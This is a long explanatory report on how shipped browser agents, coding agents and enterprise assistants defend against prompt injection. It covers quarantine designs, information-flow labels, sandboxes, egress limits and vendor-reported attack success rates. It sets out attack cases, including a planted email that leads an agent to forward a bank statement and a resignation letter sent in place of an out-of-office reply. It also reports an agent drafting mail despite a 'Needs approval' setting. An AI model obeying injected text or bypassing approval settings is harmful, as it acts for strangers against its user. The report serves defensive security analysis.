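# Isolation in shipped AI agent products, 2024 to 2026: what browser agents, coding agents and enterprise assistants put in place

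## Prompt injection and the kinds of defence against it

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to carry out tasks for its user. Between 2024 and 2026 companies released many such products, chiefly browser agents, coding agents and assistants that search a firm's mail and documents. All of them work on material that strangers can write, which exposes them to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will process. If the attack succeeds, the agent carries out those instructions with the user's accounts and permissions. The term dates from 2022, and nobody has since found a general solution. Developers rely on several kinds of defence, which differ a good deal in what they stop and in how much they limit what the user can do with the agent.

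### How an agent works, and where the weakness lies

A language model only produces text, so it relies on other code to carry out its requests, as Willison (2023) explains in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The developer tells the model in advance that a certain pattern, such as "search_email" followed by search terms, stands for a request. Ordinary code scans the model's output for the pattern, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next prompt. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until it has an answer for the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, describe the same loop more formally and stress that the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results all go into a single memory, the model's context. Separators mark where one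 piece ends and the next begins, but the model processes the whole as one sequence.

Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise the day's email. The assistant calls the mail tool, and forty messages enter its context. One, from a stranger, looks like a delivery notice but also tells AI assistants to find the latest bank statement and forward it to a given address. The context now holds plain-English requests from both the user and the stranger, and nothing in the model's construction guarantees that it will follow only the user's. If it follows the stranger's too, it writes a request to forward the statement, the code runs that request, and the user sees an ordinary summary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a very similar example, in which an agent sets out to answer the night's email and ends up sharing bank statements.

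Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database cannot run data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no such fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far, and has no separate internal channels for instructions and data. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate the weakness, and advises them to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to limit what a confused model can do.

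The attack on the bank statement is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads, without using the assistant. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection and compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running unknown code. An attacker can put instructions on a web page that an agent may later read, or send them by email. The paper already considered mail assistants, and noted that a program that both reads and sends mail could pass the injection on to other inboxes.

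Any text or image that someone other than the user or the product's maker could have written is therefore untrusted content, however harmless it looks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a command edited into a Wikipedia article, while effective recent ones resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It worked half the time in tests with one particular user request.

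OpenAI analyses such attacks with a pair of terms from older security work. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous once the agent is under that influence. In the example the source is the inbox, open to anyone who knows the address, and the sink is the forwarding function. An attacker needs both, and a thief also needs something worth stealing. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, accordingly follows Willison in counting three ingredients: private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, fails if any of them is missing. The task itself often settles one. Nobody can summarise an inbox without reading what strangers have written in it, so the defender has to work on the private data or on the channel.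 (Sabotage needs less. An instruction to delete the inbox requires no outside channel.)

### Making the model resist

Model-level defences are meant to make the model notice or ignore injected instructions. Developers train the model on examples of attacks, write prompts that mark outside text as data, or use a classifier to screen incoming text. Wang and colleagues distinguish text filters from changes to the model, but the success of both depends on how a model responds to a given piece of text.

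In the example, a well-trained model ignores the stranger's sentence or flags it to the user as suspicious, and still delivers the summary. Few other defences inconvenience the user so little, but some attacks still succeed. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call these measures heuristic because they give some protection but no guarantee. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks earns a failing grade in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. That argument is strongest where attackers can easily retry, as they can by rewording and resending an email. Rewording also defeats lists of forbidden phrases, as David C points out. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a mature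 attack becomes as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

The other defences rely on a rule or a person outside the model. A rule enforced by ordinary code is a deterministic control, because its result doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the injected text.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Access control determines which data and tools the agent may use. To summarise mail, an assistant needs permission to read it but not to send it. If the developer withholds the forwarding function for this task, the assistant cannot carry out the stranger's instruction to forward mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simple version in which the model commits to a set of tools at the start and the system disables the rest. David C reports a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, that when a model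 processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to forward the user's mail, so an assistant with the stranger's message in its context should have none either.

The difficulty begins when the user wants the agent to send replies as well as write summaries. A conventional permission check tests whether the user may open the bank statement and whether the user may send mail. The user may do both, so the check lets the agent forward the statement. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has real authority and uses it for the wrong party.

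A sandbox is a boundary, set by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component of an agent access to only part of the file system, limited network access and no credentials without an explicit grant. If the stranger's email had contained an instruction to wipe the user's disk, as in the attack in the UT Austin slides, an agent whose shell runs in a sandbox could have destroyed only the files inside the sandbox.

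The same sandbox does nothing to stop the theft of the bank statement. The statement is an attachment in a mail account on a distant server, and the agent reaches it through a mail tool it is permitted to use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* acknowledges that a sandbox protects completely only if all relevant effects pass through it. The mail tool's effects do not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same gap in an agent that answers questions from a company's database. Sandboxing the agent's code prevents many attacks there, but data can still leak through the analyses and charts the agent produces.

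An egress limit restricts where the agent or its programs may send data, usually to a list of approved addresses. The UT Austin slides describe an agent that reviews a code contribution containing a hidden request to upload a private key. An egress limit blocks the upload, and a file system sandbox stops the agent from reading the key. Restoring a saved checkpoint of the project would not help, because disclosure cannot be undone. In the email example, an egress limit would stop a variant in which the stranger wants the statement uploaded to a website. The limit also has to cover links and images. Willison pointed out in 2023 that a link the user clicks, or an image the assistant merely displays, can carry private data to the server behind it. An ordinary list of addresses does not stop forwarding, because the message leaves through the user's own mail provider. The limit would have to apply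 to recipients, for instance by allowing mail only to people in the user's address book.

A confirmation prompt shows the user the message and the recipient, and the assistant waits for approval before sending any mail. Someone who asked only for a summary has good reason to refuse, so the prompt probably works in this example. But it depends on people reading it. Willison expected users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of tired reviewers who approve unsafe actions. A product can ask less often by remembering earlier choices, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes, but then some later actions go through without the user seeing them. Replies are harder to check than unexpected forwards, because the user did ask for the message, the recipient is right, and stolen data can be hidden in invisible characters.

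### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Even with all of these controls, the model that calls tools still reads untrusted content. A quarantine design gives that content to a separate model that cannot call tools, so the model that calls them does not read it.

The best-known version is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It has a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools; a quarantined model, which processes untrusted content and cannot call tools; and a controller, which is ordinary software. When the user asks for the summary, the privileged model requests the day's mail. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the messages to the quarantined model, stores its output as VAR2 and again returns only the name. Finally,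 the privileged model requests that VAR2 be displayed, and the controller shows the text to the user.

The stranger's sentence reaches only a model without tools. That model may well follow it, but it cannot send the bank statement anywhere. Willison lets that model's output pass directly to the privileged model only if the controller can verify it, for example when the output is one category from a fixed list.

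The summary can still be manipulated. It may leave out a message or include instructions to paste private text into a website, and Willison acknowledged that the pattern could not prevent the second of these. He also called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes the software more complicated and worse to use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more serious gap, which Willison reports. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address. The attacker has only supplied a value for an action already in the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) write in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that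 the dual-LLM pattern stops an attacker from controlling which actions happen, while a second technique, information-flow control, stops the attacker's data from reaching the actions.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data reaches a sink. The examples that Garby and colleagues give use two labels, "untrusted" and "secret", and a value can carry either, both or neither. Whatever the program computes from several values carries all their labels. So if the bank statement is secret and the stranger's email untrusted, text that a model writes after reading both is secret and untrusted. The conversation also carries the labels of everything that has entered it. A developer can then write a rule for the forwarding tool, for example that it must refuse any recipient whose address is labelled "untrusted". This rule would block both Bob's address, which comes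 from the notes, and the address in the stranger's email. Access control decides who may open the statement, and information-flow control, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it, governs where the contents may go afterwards.

Labels spread easily, so one email from a stranger can mark a whole conversation as untrusted and block a reply the user wants. Keeping the data in named variables outside the conversation, as the dual-LLM pattern does, reduces this spread, and the research systems CaMeL and FIDES combine such variables with labels. Designers also build in exceptions: endorsement lets untrusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification releases a secret. Garby and colleagues consider these exceptions hard to audit. They add that the guarantee holds only where data is tracked, and that existing systems rarely track it everywhere.

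Researchers disagree about how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant much like the one in the example and conclude that a quarantine would not make it less useful for most purposes, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on what a stranger has written. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it finds, tested eight defences, and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some defences that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, or refused so early that complex tasks became impossible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reasoned from designs and measured nothing, while Wang and colleagues chose the kind of task on which isolation does worst. Both may be right, in which case the loss of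 usefulness depends on how often users ask an agent to carry out the instructions in a message rather than summarise it.

### Isolating a machine and isolating information

Wang and colleagues list two kinds of isolation, of environments and of planning. Sandboxes isolate environments by limiting what a program can access, while quarantine and information-flow designs isolate planning by limiting what untrusted text can influence. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes sandboxing, which contains the damage once an attacker has compromised an agent, from controls on the agent's reasoning or output.

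A product can have a sandbox without any quarantine. If the mail assistant runs in a fresh virtual machine with an empty disk, and the provider destroys the machine after every task, nothing on the user's laptop is at risk. But the assistant still reads the stranger's sentence and holds the key to the mail account, so it can still forward the bank statement. If a dual-LLM assistant instead runs directly on the laptop with no sandbox, the sentence cannot trigger a forward, but no boundary prevents the privileged model from deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

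How much a missing quarantine matters depends on where the valuable assets are. A coding agent mostly endangers files, credentials and network connections on one machine, and a strict sandbox with an egress limit can protect most of those. An agent that works in the user's mail or logged-in websites endangers what is in those accounts. It must be able to use the accounts to do its job, so a boundary around the machine doesn't protect them.

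## How to find out what a product isolates

The word "sandboxed" on a product page may refer to a virtual machine, a list of permitted network addresses or a folder that the agent cannot leave. None of these protects a mailbox. Five questions, asked in this order, establish which boundaries a product has:

1. Where does the agent run?
2. Whose accounts and files can it use?
3. Does the model that reads untrusted content also call the tools?
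4. Where can data leave, and does code or the model enforce the limit?
5. Is the protection on by default, and who can switch it off?

### What the answers look like

Where an agent runs determines what it can damage without using anyone's account. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of open-source coding agents, describes five that run every command inside a container, a packaged environment with its own file system, so that commands never touch the user's files directly. Agents without containers rely on anything from human supervision to a second model's judgement. A container shares the host machine's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a command escape the container. The Mac sandbox presented in *SideKernel* (2026) uses small virtual machines instead.

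Account access needs a separate check, because an agent on a remote machine can still be logged in to the user's accounts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined the settings of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a browser on a remote machine, which should keep an attacker away from the user's laptop. But Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent freely opened Gmail, for which ChatGPT otherwise needed permission. Old permissions also need checking. Once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app, and a session reopened from the history still had access.

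Whether one model both reads and acts is the hardest thing to establish from outside, especially when the product is closed-source, as all five of these are. Ordinary behaviour gives a clue. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, and the agent then takes steps the user never named, text from the mailbox is determining its actions, which a strict quarantine would prevent. A vendor's assurance that the agent obeys only its user is weaker evidence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this property source authorization and explains that checking it requires knowing which input led to an action. That has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Unless the vendor describes a separate reading model or labels on the data, the assurance probably rests on training.

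It helps to list the exits: web requests, messages, forms, links, images and shared files. Each reveals data to different parties. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, point out that saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to both the mail provider and the recipient. For each exit, the reader needs to know what decides whether data may pass. A list of addresses checked by ordinary code is a deterministic control. A second model that reviews outgoing messages is another model-level defence, and the text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

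A protection reaches more users if it is on by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, records that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for its commands that the user turns on by typing an instruction. It is unclear how many users do so. *SideKernel* estimates that only a minority run any sandbox, but the estimate is anecdotal and the paper presents a sandbox of its own. It also matters whether the user, a company administrator or only the vendor can turn the protection off. If the agent can edit the settings file, an injected instruction may be able to turn off the protection.

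### "Did not" and "cannot"

Suppose a tester sends an email assistant 100 messages with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows none of them. The tester has learned that the assistant did not forward any data. But an assistant that follows one such message in a hundred would still pass this test about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that later attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

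A statement that an agent "cannot" do something is a claim about the software around the model. If code withholds a function or refuses a recipient, the model's decision and the number of attempts make no difference. Stanley and colleagues built a research system called GAAP on this principle. It tracks individual items of private data, such as a passport number, and its code blocks their release to any party the user has not approved. GAAP stopped every disclosure attack in the tests but lowered task success by up to 10%. The case for it doesn't depend on that test result, because the check works even when the model has been fooled. GAAP only covers disclosure, so a misled agent could still cancel the user's flight.

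A claim that an agent "cannot" do something holds only if the code enforcing the limit works and every route to the action passes through that code. IronClaw, an agent that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes, confines the tools it calls directly to one workspace and a list of web addresses. It does not confine tools that it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Code can also have flaws, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes. A tester can check both conditions but cannot try every sentence that might persuade a model.

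A log of the agent's actions may not settle the matter either. Siu and colleagues give the example of a file deletion, which is routine if the user asked for it and an attack if an outsider did. The log entry would look the same in both cases.

### Which evidence to trust

Incident reports are the best evidence for judging a claim of isolation, followed by independent tests, vendor documentation and system cards. The order would differ for other questions.

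Incident reports are the first thing to check because a single confirmed breach disproves a claim that something cannot happen. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents. One is Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity. Security researchers reported in 2025 that it could execute the content of a malicious page as commands. The date of a report matters because the vendor may have since fixed the fault. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a product is secure, particularly if it is new and few people have attacked it.

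Independent testers can read the source code, try to break in, or use the product as a customer would. Reading the code is the best way to confirm that a boundary exists. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* and found that safety controls vary widely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms, while a minimal research agent only limits cost and number of steps. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, so they had to work from a snapshot in circulation.

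Tests from the customer's side can catch a setting that doesn't do what its name suggests. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for a mail tool, and Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. They concluded that a model sometimes grants approval under this setting, and the only way they found to prevent it was to remove the tool. They also warn that closed products change quickly and may behave differently from one run to the next. University of Washington researchers have also tested which sites browser agents can read. Readers of any such test should check whether it tried the boundary or only the model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found permissions based on a user's role insufficient, because untrusted input influences what the agent does with them.

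Vendor documentation is often the only source for a product's defaults and for how closed products work internally. Specific statements, such as "the agent can reach only the addresses on this list", are useful because outsiders can check them. But documentation describes what the vendor intended. Staufer and colleagues recorded from public material that ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. Some months later, Michael and Roesner found no opportunity to approve or deny its actions. Perhaps they never reached a checkout, or OpenAI had changed the product, but a buyer with only the documentation would have expected more interruptions than they encountered. A test that the vendor mentions without publishing details is the same level of evidence as documentation. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, names the firm that tested its Breeze agents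 but publishes neither the method nor the results.

System cards are developers' published reports of their own safety tests on a model or product. They are useful for judging how well a model resists attack, but a resistance rate measures how often the agent did not carry out an attack, not whether isolation would have stopped it. Many cards also cover only the model. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A detailed description of a sandbox in a system card deserves the same weight as documentation.

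*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses a stronger kind of evidence, in which outside evaluators work within a company and examine its agents' permissions, sandboxes and egress limits. The paper covers agents that developers run internally, so these assessments would have to be extended to shipped products before customers could learn about those products from them.

### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

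The Index is the broadest attempt so far to record what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidate agents and kept the 30 that met their criteria for autonomy, impact and public availability as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms. They excluded products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Seven of them filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They relied on public information and did no experimental testing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23% responded, and companies made substantive comments on four of the 30 entries.

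| What public material documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on permissions and tools, in consumer products | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection, in consumer products | 7 |
| Approval for file edits, commands and similar operations | 3 |
| Approval only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments | 4 |
| Live oversight of critical actions ("watch mode") | 5 |
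| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The approval counts cover different mechanisms, and some agents may appear under more than one, so adding the counts does not give a total number of agents. The nine agents with documented sandboxes are mainly command-line tools and browser agents. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but no sandboxing.

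The other 21 agents may still have sandboxes. The Index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. Comet, for instance, has no documented containment beyond measures against prompt injection, but Perplexity may run more internally. The companies had a chance to correct the drafts, which makes missing documentation slightly stronger evidence that a feature is absent, but most of them never replied. A buyer can reasonably record "unknown" and plan as if the protection were missing. A buyer could also overestimate protection, because Claude Code's sandbox counts as documented although the user has to enable it.

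None of the Index's 45 fields covers whether the model that reads untrusted content also calls the tools. The Index is therefore useful for finding out where an agent runs, what permissions it has and what some of its defaults are, but it is almost no help with quarantine.

In mid-2026, the Index's website still listed the 2025 edition as current. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), also found limited information about safety, but Staufer and colleagues kept only nine of its fields unchanged, so the two editions' figures do not show a trend. The nearest later survey is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, in which Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026. Written policies, run-time approval and settings for the agent's scope each appeared in at least 14 of them. All three depend on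 people choosing well or paying attention.

### A travel assistant, judged by the five questions

A hypothetical assistant books trips and reads the user's email to find confirmations and itineraries. Its vendor says it runs in a virtual machine in the cloud, which the vendor deletes after each trip. The assistant cannot reach anything on the user's laptop, and the user cannot turn this arrangement off. The assistant does well on location, although the only evidence is documentation.

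The product does much worse at isolating accounts. The assistant has permission to send mail and to read the entire mailbox, including a passport scan from an old visa application. It also stores a payment card. Deleting the virtual machine protects neither the mailbox nor the card.

The vendor's documentation doesn't mention a separate reading model. A tester asks the assistant to "follow the check-in instructions in the hotel's message", and it opens the message, follows a link and fills in a form that the user never described. The hotel's text evidently influenced the tool calls, though one trial cannot reveal the design. A sensible way to record this is "no quarantine found, and behaviour suggests none".

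Data can leave by two main routes, the browser and email. Ordinary code limits the browser to a list of airline and hotel sites, so an injected instruction cannot send the passport scan to an unlisted site. Email can go to anyone, and the only check is a classifier that looks for suspicious messages. The vendor reports that the classifier caught every attack in an internal test, but this does not show that no attack could get past it. Legitimate email can leak data as well. Stanley and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email a flight confirmation to a friend, when the confirmation may contain the passport number that the airline received at check-in. The site list does not cover email, and a classifier trained on attacks would be unlikely to flag the message.

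The assistant asks for confirmation before every payment by default, but the user can tick a box to stop the requests. It never asks for confirmation before sending mail.

This product isolates the user's machine but leaves the mailbox exposed. A malicious hotel message cannot affect the laptop, and it cannot trigger a payment as long as the payment prompts are on and the user reads them. It can still get the passport scan emailed to a stranger if both the model and the classifier fail to recognise the attack. The vendor could prevent this by having code restrict outgoing mail to companies the user already has a booking with. The user would then have to email any new hotel themselves, and real vendors have differed over how much inconvenience of that kind to accept.

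## Model-level defences, and what vendors say they cannot do

Only a classifier that looked for suspicious messages protected the travel assistant's mailbox. Most vendors rely on such model-level defences to some degree, partly because they inconvenience users little. Vendors have also publicly admitted that these defences fail, and several have published how often.

### Ranking, marking and screening text

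An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions by authority. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's requests, and a web page or email has no authority. Developers train the model on conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a conflicting instruction, and the model is rewarded for writing the summary. OpenAI uses the term for its research on getting models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Anthropic described similar training in a November 2025 post about its Chrome extension. The company places injections in simulated web pages and rewards its model, Claude, for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound official or urgent. The training gives the model a strong tendency to respect the ranking, but no reliable way of identifying who wrote a given sentence.

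Spotlighting helps with that by marking the untrusted text. In the simplest version, the application wraps a retrieved page in tags and tells the model that anything between them is material to read. Other versions alter the whole text, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual symbol, so that every sentence is marked. Microsoft uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and so does Google, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. But the marks are only more text for the model to interpret. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder, and lists marking among techniques that make a successful attack less likely but still possible.

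Injection classifiers are separate models that screen content for attacks. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context, including images and misleading buttons, and changes Claude's behaviour when a classifier finds an attack. Chrome's classifier runs in parallel with the model that plans the agent's next step. If it judges that a page deliberately targets the model, it blocks actions based on that page. OpenAI uses monitors, which its engineers can update for a new attack faster than they can retrain the agent. Thresholds are hard to set because a colleague's request for a document looks much like an attacker's, so a classifier strict enough to catch every attack would probably also interfere with ordinary mail. Parker acknowledges that Chrome's classifier cannot flag everything that might influence the model.

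### OpenAI's trained attacker

All these defences depend on someone finding the attacks before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company automated part of that search for the agent in Atlas, the browser it had launched in October. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. In this method, a model makes attempts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

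OpenAI's attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as though it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a serious attack can take many steps and its success is visible only at the end. It reports attacks that steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, some using strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had found.

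In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, takes the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trains new versions of its agent against the attacks that succeed, and uses the records to improve its monitors and the model's safety instructions. It sent one retrained model to all Atlas users that month. After the update, the agent recognised the resignation email and flagged it to the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, which is evidence that OpenAI fixed an attack it already knew about. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful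 injections overall, and OpenAI's post gives no success rates.

Some outside specialists doubt that the method solves the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. A trained attacker seems prone to such repetition because its training rewards whatever has worked before.

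OpenAI has nevertheless extended the approach. Its *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, presents a later attacker trained by self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it also trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, this way.

### What the vendors concede

In the week Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that prompt injection was unsolved. Nolan (2025) quotes his post in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*. Other vendors made comparable statements over the following year, most recently Anthropic in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) and Google in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* (November 2026).

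| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Dane Stuckey of OpenAI, quoted by Nolan | "a frontier, unsolved security problem" |
| 7 November 2025 | OpenAI | "a hard, open problem" |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, on browser agents | "far from a solved problem" |
| 8 December 2025 | Parker, of Google's Chrome security team | "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection" |
| 8 December 2025 | David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | "may never be totally mitigated" |
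| 22 December 2025 | OpenAI | "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" |
| 2026 | Anthropic, on browser agents | "a moving target" |
| November 2026 | Google | "no detector catches every injection attempt" |

These sources concede different amounts. Stuckey and Anthropic describe the problem as unsolved so far, and Anthropic still aims for agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injection. David C and OpenAI, in its December post, doubt that a complete solution will ever come. Parker's remark is about one component, the planning model that reads web pages, and most of his post describes other parts of Chrome that are meant to contain the damage. Google's later concession affects the product most directly. Google writes that because detectors miss some attacks, rules outside the model restrict which links Gemini can open.

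In November 2025 OpenAI reported that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale, and in December it wrote that it expected faster discovery of attacks to reduce the real-world risk. In March 2026 it still credited safety training with stopping most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT, by making the agent refuse, with a separate check on outgoing links for the remainder. It also asks users to give narrow instructions and stay logged out where the task allows. Nolan quotes Willison's impression of Atlas at launch that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times.

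Anthropic has given its browser agent more freedom while acknowledging that prompt injection remains a risk. In August 2025 it advised against letting its browser extension act without human approval. By 2026 the extension by default approved actions it judged safe. When Anthropic announced the extension's release to every paying customer, it said its improved defences had made it confident enough to do so, but it also called injection a moving target. It evidently thinks the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

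Microsoft developed FIDES, the information-flow system, alongside spotlighting and a detection product called Prompt Shields, which suggests that it also considers marking and detection insufficient. PYMNTS describes FIDES as a way to prevent indirect injection deterministically. Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's Comet, found that commands hidden in images or in the text of web pages could steer Comet's agent.

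David C, who does not sell agents, advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

### How often attacks succeed

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of passing a test with 100 messages.

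Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at three points from a test by Gray Swan, a security company. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts at the same initial rate would have given about 38% and 99%. (The second 63% is a coincidence, since the single-attempt rate here was nearly five times higher.)

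The gap has two likely causes. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are hard, so once the easy ones have fallen, the remaining attempts all go into the hard ones. Attempts also resemble one another, so when one fails, a close copy will probably fail too. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. One who learns from each failure, as OpenAI's trained attacker does, may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. David C's post links to *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper about attackers who adapt to a defence after its designers have settled on it. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and may be detected while doing so. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and a measured curve like Gray Swan's is better evidence.

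Anthropic's 2025 results for its browser extension depend heavily on how the success rate is defined. Before the August pilot, the company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, according to the press report *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate". In November, Anthropic tested the extension against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the new safeguards. But these rates are shares of all the attacks the model encountered. With the new safeguards, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is at least 1.4% and probably a good deal higher. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

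OpenAI's 50% success rate for the email about restructuring comes from one finished attack paired with one broad request, to research the day's emails and check every source. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials. The figure doesn't show how often an average attack succeeds, but this one did get past a product that already had trained defences.

The 2026 results come from more varied tests. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results from the Opus 5 card. Gray Swan works closely with the developers it tests, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on its public competition in indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that it says it funds and controls itself.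 iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported the first results in December 2026.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
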